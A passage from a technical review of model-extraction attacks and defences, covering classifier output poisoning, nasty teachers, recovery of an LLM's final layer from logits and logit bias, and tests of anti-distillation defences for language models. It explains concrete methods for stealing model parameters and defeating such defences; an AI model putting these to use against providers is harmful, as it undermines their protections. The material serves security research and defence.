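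The fixed order of the list matters because, if the service always chose the nearest stored vector, adding a new one could change its answer to an old query. That change would reveal that the clean answer lay near the boundary between two vectors. Tang and colleagues tried this on Caltech256, and repeating 50,000 queries changed 2,335 answers. Averaging the old and new answers for those images cut the extractor's mean recovery error from 0.300 to 0.193.

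ModelGuard-S held the best copy of the bird classifier to 55.56% accuracy, close to the 53.33% that an extractor achieved against a label-only service. On the other three datasets, the best copy appears to be 0.6 to 1.5 points less accurate against ModelGuard-S than against the label-only service. That can't be a real advantage, because an extractor could read the labels from ModelGuard-S's answers and average them over shifted images. Tang and colleagues averaged the stored vectors instead, so the maximum accuracy they report against ModelGuard-S is slightly too low.

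### Antidistillation sampling for classifiers

Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling in 2025 for language models. Ullah and Khojasteh adapted it to classifiers. Like prediction poisoning, it chooses false answers that should harm training, but it needs no gradient calculation for each query. The owner prepares the defence once:

1. Train a small proxy network to stand in for an unknown copy.
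2. On held-out images, compute the gradient g of the proxy's disagreement with the victim.
3. Save two versions of the proxy, one with its weights θ shifted by +εg and one with them shifted by −εg.

For each query, the service runs both versions and computes a score for every class i:

Δ_i = [log p_i(x; θ + εg) − log p_i(x; θ − εg)] / (2ε)

Moving the weights along g makes the proxy agree less with the victim. If Δ_i is positive, the same move also raises the probability of class i, so an extractor who learns to raise that probability should get a worse copy. The service adds λΔ_i to the victim's log-probability for each class and applies the softmax.

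Used directly, this hurt the victim more than the copy. On CIFAR-100 at λ = 0.5, the victim lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the copy only 5.9, because the scores take no account of how close the second class already is to the first. Ullah and Khojasteh's version, ADS-C, therefore reduces λ separately for each input:

λ(x) = min over rivals j of (gap_j − m) / (Δ_j − Δ_top)

The minimum covers only classes that are gaining on the top one, and the result is kept between zero and the chosen λ. The term gap_j is the top logit minus the logit of class j, and m = 0.05 is a safety margin. The top class then provably stays the same for every input, so the victim's accuracy doesn't change.

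| Copy trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended probabilities | 81.44% | 47.34% |
| ADS-C probabilities, λ = 3 | 51.80% | 29.95% |
| Labels | 81.55% | 47.01% |

Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that the defence reverses the incentive to train on probabilities. It does, but the table also shows that an extractor loses nothing by training on labels alone, because these victim models were so confident that their labels were already as useful as their undefended probabilities. Returning only labels would not have protected these models, so ADS-C does not protect them against an extractor who knows to switch to labels.

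Repeating a query doesn't help an extractor against ADS-C, because the same input always gets the same answer. Ullah and Khojasteh did not test an extractor who tries to estimate the scores and subtract them, or one who averages the answers to slightly shifted images.

### Teachers trained to be bad teachers

An owner can also build the misleading probabilities into the network's weights. The best-known method is the nasty teacher, which Ma, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. The "teacher" is the victim here, and the extractor's copy is the model it is meant to teach badly. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, give its training loss as

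L_label(nasty(x), y) − ω · τ² · KL(nasty(x), ordinary(x))

where L_label is the usual loss on hard labels. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second term rewards it for moving its probabilities, at temperature τ, away from those of an ordinary network trained for the same task, and ω sets how much this counts. This is roughly the reverse of distillation. The resulting network usually names the right class but gives a few wrong classes almost as much probability, so a copy learns false resemblances. *MISLEADER*, described earlier, has a similar penalty aimed at a simulated copy.

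Jandial and colleagues devised two attacks. The simpler one divides the nasty teacher's logits by a very high temperature, at least 50, and mixes the result with the correct hard label. A nasty teacher might, for example, give a picture of a 7 the logits (10, 9, 0), a false near-tie between 7 and 1.

| Training target | 7 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty teacher at T = 4 | 0.537 | 0.419 | 0.044 |
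| Nasty teacher at T = 50 | 0.357 | 0.350 | 0.293 |
| Equal mixture of the T = 50 row and the label | 0.679 | 0.175 | 0.146 |

The false peak is almost gone. Jandial and colleagues argue that the high temperature brings out relationships between classes that the nasty teacher had hidden. But the mixture in this example is close to an ordinary smoothed label, so part of the benefit may come from ignoring most of the teacher's output. The attack assumes that the extractor has correct labels, but the extractor could use the victim's top class instead.

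In their other attack, the extractor uses the nasty teacher's own loss to train a new network that stays accurate but differs from the nasty teacher, then another that differs from the new network, and so on. Each network has its own false peaks, and averaging the networks' outputs gives probabilities similar to an ordinary teacher's. Jandial and colleagues report that their attacks increased learning from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%.

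Other owners train their models to give sparse outputs, in which only a few classes get noticeable probability. Yilmaz and Keles (2025) use adversarial examples to train such a model, which they call an adversarial sparse teacher. Sparse outputs resemble truncated ones, and an extractor can train on the teacher's top class alone as long as that class is usually right.

### Going below the limit

To protect a model better than a label-only service does, the owner has to return some wrong labels, and the errors have to depend on the input. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) argues that flipping labels with a constant probability doesn't work, because learning algorithms can cope with such noise.

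Adaptive misinformation checks whether each query resembles the victim's training data. If it doesn't, the answer comes mainly from a second network trained to be wrong. In Tang and colleagues' bird test, this cut the accuracy of a copy trained on labels from 49.10% to 27.27%, while the victim's accuracy fell only from 82.19% to 81.22%. But a copy trained on the altered probabilities still reached 52.09%, so the extractor could do better by training on the probabilities instead of the labels.

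Stronger settings reduce accuracy more for honest users. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a study of label-only extraction, reports that a CIFAR-10 victim model's accuracy fell from 91.56% to 85.14% under the strictest of three settings of the adaptive misinformation defense.

The method also depends on extractors sending unusual images, since an extractor whose images resembled the customers' would mostly get unaltered answers. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that defences which poison every answer avoid this dependence but can change each answer only slightly, to avoid harming honest users. It combines a detector with random poisoning and claims strong protection for both labels and probabilities.

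Ullah and Khojasteh measured the effect of wrong labels by removing ADS-C's limit on λ for a random 10% of inputs, which changed some of the top classes. On CIFAR-100, the victim lost 6.4 points of accuracy, and a copy trained on its labels fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, or about 1.3 points for each point the victim lost. On CIFAR-10, the copy lost about one point for each point the victim lost.

### What honest users lose

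ADS-C and ModelGuard don't affect customers who read only the top class. The reverse sigmoid can, because it raises tiny probabilities so much that one may overtake a top class that isn't dominant. On CIFAR-10, the protected model's top class matched the original's on only 85% of images. Accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, so many of the changed labels must have been wrong already.

Altering the outputs does more harm to users who rely on the probabilities. One CIFAR-10 victim model assigned "dog" a probability of 92% for a picture of a dog. ADS-C raised the probability of "ship" until it reached the safety margin of 0.05, which left "dog" only about 5% more likely than "ship". A customer who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would send this one, even though the model's original confidence was high. The ranking of the classes below the top one is also false by design.

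The best argument for altering probabilities instead of withholding them is that altered probabilities can still help spot images unlike anything the classifier was trained to recognise. Tang and colleagues tested this by measuring the chance that a familiar image gets a higher confidence score than an unfamiliar one. With ModelGuard-S, that chance stayed at 80% or more for ε up to 0.75, and mostly above 70% up to ε = 1.5. A label-only service gives every image the same score, so it does no better than guessing, at 50%.

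Some defences also slow the service down. Tang and colleagues found that prediction poisoning and ModelGuard-W slowed responses significantly, while rounding, the reverse sigmoid and ModelGuard-S added little delay. ADS-C runs two small extra networks for every query.

### Adversarial examples are unaffected

A defence that preserves the top class for every input leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so an altered image X + δ fools the defended model exactly when it fools the undefended one. Ullah and Khojasteh prove that ADS-C preserves the top class for every input, which means it can't remove any adversarial examples.

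Altering the probabilities leaves the labels unchanged, so attacks that use only labels work as before. The Boundary Attack and its successors take the same steps. An attacker who trains a copy on labels gets the same copy, and adversarial examples made on it transfer just as often. An attacker who has the weights can run the model without the altering step.

Altered outputs can obstruct an attacker who estimates gradients from the returned probabilities. With ModelGuard-S, for example, a small change to an image often leaves the returned vector unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. This is another case of gradient masking, which the attacker can bypass by using labels instead of probabilities.

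A nasty teacher is a newly trained network, so its decision boundaries may differ from an ordinary network's, but its loss doesn't push them away from natural images. Adaptive misinformation changes some decisions by giving wrong answers, which doesn't make the classifier more reliable.

Experiments that test one of these defences against both adversarial examples and model extraction are hard to find. Taesung Lee and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Ullah and Khojasteh all mention that a stolen copy can help an attacker fool the victim, but they measure only how good the copies are. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) describes a defence that flips some labels in the victim's training set. Its inventors say this makes the model more robust to evasion and therefore less likely to reveal its decision boundary. The defence changes the training data instead of the outputs,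 so it can at least move the boundary. But it is doubtful that robustness makes a model harder to copy, since Khaled and colleagues found that their adversarially trained victims were, if anything, easier to copy.

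## Does the answer change for large language models?

The answer is much the same for large language models, but soft labels matter less. Developers usually distil these models from text, so a distilled model may never have been trained on soft labels, and most services now return text with few or no probabilities. In 2024, two research groups used exposed probabilities to recover secret details of commercial models. Other researchers have since tried to make the text itself harder to learn from, but most of the defences tested in 2026 failed against at least one kind of extractor.

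### A label for every token

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies the softmax, as a classifier does for its classes. It then picks one token and adds it to the text. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for GPT-4.

A language model's finished text contains one hard label per token. An answer of 500 tokens gives an extractor 500 labels, while an image classifier gives one per query. Unless the temperature is zero, the model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so an extractor can estimate the probabilities by repeating a question. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 as the first token, about 70 of 100 answers will start with it. The number of repeats needed grows quickly for later tokens, because the answers diverge.

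Distillation from text works like label-only extraction of a classifier. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which someone collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student on the pairs. Stanford's Alpaca, an early example mentioned in *DistillGuard*, learned from 52,000 instructions and answers generated by GPT-3.5. A developer who owns the teacher can train on its full token probabilities instead, but an outsider usually can't. A language model described as "distilled" therefore may or may not have been trained on soft labels.

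### How logits reveal the final layer

Some services used to return enough probabilities for an outsider to work out part of the model exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how. The last step of a language model multiplies its hidden state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W with one row per token:

z = W · g(x)

Here x is the prompt, g(x) is the hidden state, z is the vector of logits and h is the model's width, usually a few thousand. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the logits can't vary freely, and every logit vector lies in the same h-dimensional subspace.

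For example, a hypothetical model has four tokens, a width of 2, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sees only the last column of the table.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The logits for C are twice those for A plus those for B. Every later answer will also be some combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that the width is 2. The first two answers also determine W up to a linear change. The attacker can't determine W more precisely from the logits alone, because multiplying W by an invertible matrix and the hidden states by its inverse leaves every logit the same.

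Real logits contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition, which measures how much the answers vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after the h-th direction, where h is the model's width. For five of the six openly available models they tested, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

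The attack works only if the model has more outputs than hidden dimensions. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs and usually hundreds of dimensions in its last hidden layer, so the attack can't recover its final layer from its logits.

### From log-probabilities to logits

Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to prevent an unwanted word. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. They added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five next to the token R that was already the most likely. If y stands for the returned log-probabilities, the gap between the original logits is

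z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query gives four such gaps. Repeating the query for enough tokens and prompts gives the vectors required for the attack. OpenAI allowed the experiment on five of its models and confirmed the widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
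| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson and colleagues (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. From nearly 6,000 outputs of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated a width of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed the true width was 4,096, because faulty outputs would inflate the estimate and developers traditionally choose powers of two. The second reason is weak, because the confirmed width of babbage-002 is 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

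Defensive distillation produces larger logits, but these would not stop this attack. Multiplying every logit by 20 leaves the number of independent directions unchanged, so an attacker could still recover the width from log-probabilities.

Hiding the probabilities increases the number of queries the attack needs but doesn't prevent it as long as users can set a bias. The attacker raises one token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. Searching for a classifier's boundary by halving intervals works the same way. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the most efficient attack took 0.25 queries per logit when the attacker could see the top five log-probabilities and 3.7 when it could see none, about 15 times as many.

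### Why the attack stops at one layer

The final layer is a small part of a large model. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning it, except that it reveals the model's width, which often indicates overall size. Finlayson and colleagues consider the leak useful on balance, because customers can use it to check whether a provider has changed its model without telling them.

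Extending the attack to deeper layers may be impossible from outputs alone. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network of width 64. The network's inputs varied in only eight directions, so its outputs showed only how the second-to-last layer treated those eight. Of the 2,048 independent ways to change one of that layer's matrices, 1,792 had no effect on any output. This proportion depends on the toy's narrow inputs, and a real model with more varied inputs would presumably leave less of the layer undetermined.

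Khilar also added random noise to the toy model's logits. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the width could still be recovered even when the noise was about as large as the logits. A provider could therefore obscure the weights with much less noise than it would need to hide the width. Noise large enough to hide the width would also spoil the model's answers.

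### What services return in 2026

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The researchers' suggested defences include replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens and refusing requests that use both a bias and log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues doubt that restricting log-probabilities is enough. Once somebody has found the space in which a model's logits lie, an attacker needs only about as many logits as the model's width to calculate the rest. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 1/24 of the full set. They think removing the bias would work, but customers would lose a useful feature.

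According to Libon and colleagues, few deployed models still expose token probabilities in 2026. Providers have also begun to restrict the text. OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Anthropic also removed prefilling, which let customers write the opening words of Claude's answer, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek still offers it. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed another defence, which adds fabricated tool definitions to the model's instructions.

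A service that returns only text gains nothing from saturated outputs, because it already withholds the probabilities.

### What the developers report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published statements about distillation in February 2026. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported large campaigns that used many accounts and focused on a few valuable abilities, including reasoning, tool use and coding. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI alleged in a memorandum to a US House committee that DeepSeek queried its models with automated programs and used third-party services to hide where the queries came from.

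These reports, including any figures for the number of accounts or queries, come from the companies themselves. Outsiders can't check them without the server logs, and the companies have a commercial interest in limiting what competitors may copy. The number of queries also doesn't show how much of a rival model's ability came from them. The reports are reasonable evidence that someone is collecting answers on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how well the resulting copies work.

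### Can the owner make the text a worse teacher?

A provider that returns only text can still try to defend its model by changing that text. *DistillGuard* tested nine settings of four such defences. The victim was Qwen3-14B, and the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. The extractor asked 10,000 questions once each and trained on the answers as received. The table shows the undefended copy and the strongest setting of each defence. The last column gives the share of the victim's own maths score lost to the defence.

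| Defence | Copy, maths | Copy, code | Copy, conversation (out of 10) | Victim's maths score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| Making 30% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% |
| Cutting answers at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% |

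Only removing the reasoning did much damage to the copy, and it damaged the victim more, cutting its maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. The copy still wrote code as well as before. The difference between 91.5% and 93.9% on the code test is four problems out of 164, which is probably noise.

The small effects of the other defences are hard to interpret because the copy started from a model that could already do maths and write code, and the results table doesn't include that model's scores. If the copy learned little from the victim, no defence could have taken much away. The exception is the copy trained on answers without reasoning. *DistillGuard* reports that it did substantially worse at maths than the model it started from, so it had learned from those answers to skip steps it previously took.

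### Extractors who ask again

The extractor in *DistillGuard* did not clean up the answers. Libon and colleagues study one that does, when the victim is defended by antidistillation sampling. This defence biases the victim's choice of tokens towards ones that should harm a copy. They argue that a claim about any such defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the extractor can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the service lets users send and see.

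The victim model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the copy started from Llama-3.2-3B. The extractor had 5,231 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and asked each one once in the original test of the defence. The defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the victim's by 20%.

Much of that protection disappeared when Libon and colleagues deleted repeated passages from the answers before training, which takes no extra queries. They then let the extractor query again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the copy did almost as well as one trained on undefended answers at the three weakest of the five settings. Prefilling the first word of each answer added about five points, and with larger budgets the copy recovered almost completely at all five settings.

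To ask again, an extractor must know which answers are wrong. This is easy with GSM8K, which comes with solutions, but harder with open-ended questions. Still, honest customers also ask again when they get a wrong answer, so a provider can't easily limit extractors to one attempt without limiting those customers too.

The victim in these experiments was a distilled model, trained on text generated by a larger one. Copying it worked well enough to make the defence worth testing. Libon and colleagues did not compare it with an undistilled victim, so the experiments can't show whether its own distillation made it easier or harder to copy.

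### One defence against several attacks

A defence can also work against one method of extraction and fail against another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, 2026) tested ten defences, most of them against three attacks, with 1,000 queries each. The victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the copies started from Qwen2.5-7B. The first attack, SeqKD, trains the copy directly on the victim's answers to a fixed list of questions. The second, SODA, trains the copy to prefer the victim's answers to its own. The third, QEDKS, writes new questions from templates and follows up on the victim's answers. These are the copies' average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

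| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |

DOGe fine-tunes the victim so that its answers make poor training data, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before releasing it. Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS copy's score by 3.5 points but hardly affected the SeqKD and SODA copies. The QEDKS copy still scored higher than the copies SeqKD and SODA made from the undefended victim. Liu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

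Attempts to detect extractors by their questions had equally uneven results. Two detectors, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch of QEDKS questions, which follow recognisable templates. On the ordinary questions that SeqKD sends, MMD flagged no batches and SEAT flagged 5%. Neither raised a false alarm, but the test included only four batches of benign questions.

Other defences try to prove afterwards that a model is a copy. One of them, Radioactivity, puts a hidden statistical mark in the victim's text and tests the suspect model for it. For QEDKS, the test gave p-values of about 3 × 10^-8 both for a copy trained on marked text and for one trained on unmarked text. Since the result was positive with or without the mark, it can't support an accusation of copying.

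An extractor can try to remove such marks by rewriting the answers. In experiments with Llama models, translating the answers into French and back weakened Radioactivity's evidence against a SeqKD copy, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 58.05% to 48.62%. In *DistillGuard*, by contrast, paraphrasing the victim's answers did no consistent harm. The quality of the rewriting probably explains much of the difference. A provider could also garble its answers by machine translation, but its customers would get the garbled answers too.

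Liu and colleagues also compared six attacks on an undefended victim, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, starting the copies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As with classifiers, a copy could be accurate but have low fidelity. Model Leeching, an attack that kept only the final answers from the victim's text, produced a copy that scored 61.05% on the tests, close to the best result of 61.12%, but had the lowest fidelity of the six. Fidelity in this study means that the copy's text resembles the victim's, which is a looser standard than choosing the same class.

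More queries did not make the copies more accurate. The SeqKD copy scored 60.70% after 100 queries, 61.10% after 1,000 and 60.54% after 10,000, probably because the model it started from could already answer most of the questions the copy got right. The scores are therefore a weaker measure of what an extractor gains from the victim than the term "extraction" suggests.

### Giving different accounts the same randomness

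Diao and colleagues measure the gain more directly by reporting each model's score before and after training. Their defence changes the random numbers that select the tokens but not the victim's probabilities. The provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. It then derives the random numbers from the group and the count. Two accounts that each ask their third question in the same group get the same random numbers, so their answers tend to be alike. A single account never gets the same numbers twice and can't tell that the defence is there.

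The defence is aimed at extractors who spread their queries over many accounts. With K accounts making T queries each, the upper bound on the gap between a copy's training error and its error on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under the simplest version of the defence, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, because the extra accounts return duplicates. With 50 accounts, the bound is therefore about seven times as high as it would be without the defence.

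The language experiments used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the victim model. The extractor asked it ten differently worded versions of each training problem. Questions in the same group shared their random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for sorting errors.

| Test | Copy started from | Before training | Ordinary answers | Defended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% |
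| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% |

With the defence, the copies still gained between 56% and 81% of what they would have gained without it. It was the only defence that reduced the gains without disadvantaging ordinary customers, but the copies still learned a great deal.

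The protection also depends on how the extractor divides questions among accounts. If each account asks all ten versions of each problem in its share, instead of one version of every problem, few questions from different accounts fall into the same group. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that an extractor could keep similar questions in one account, but say this would require working out how the provider groups them. A rough grouping by topic might be enough, though they did not test it. The defence also does nothing against an extractor who patiently uses a single account.

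### Adversarial prompts

For a language model, the closest equivalent of an adversarial example is an adversarial prompt, which is written to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers worry that unauthorised copies will be less resistant to such prompts. Libon and colleagues report that major providers call distillation a national-security risk partly because a copy may lack the original model's safeguards.

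The worry is plausible, since a copy learns only from the victim's answers to the extractor's questions. Somebody who sends 5,231 maths problems collects no examples of the victim refusing a request. But extractors often start from a model that already has safety training, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the copy could end up more or less resistant than the victim, depending partly on how much of that training survives.

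The four evaluations of 2026 tested maths, programming, general knowledge and conversation, but not whether distilled models resist adversarial prompts better or worse than their teachers. Research on image classifiers gives some reason for caution, because students of robust teachers usually inherited only part of the robustness, even from soft labels.

A useful experiment would train two copies of one model on the same teacher's answers, one on the text alone and the other on the full token probabilities. Researchers would then attack both students and the teacher with prompts adapted to each. A fixed list of known prompts would not be enough because, as Libon and colleagues point out, defences against adversarial prompts have repeatedly looked strong until someone designed an attack for them.
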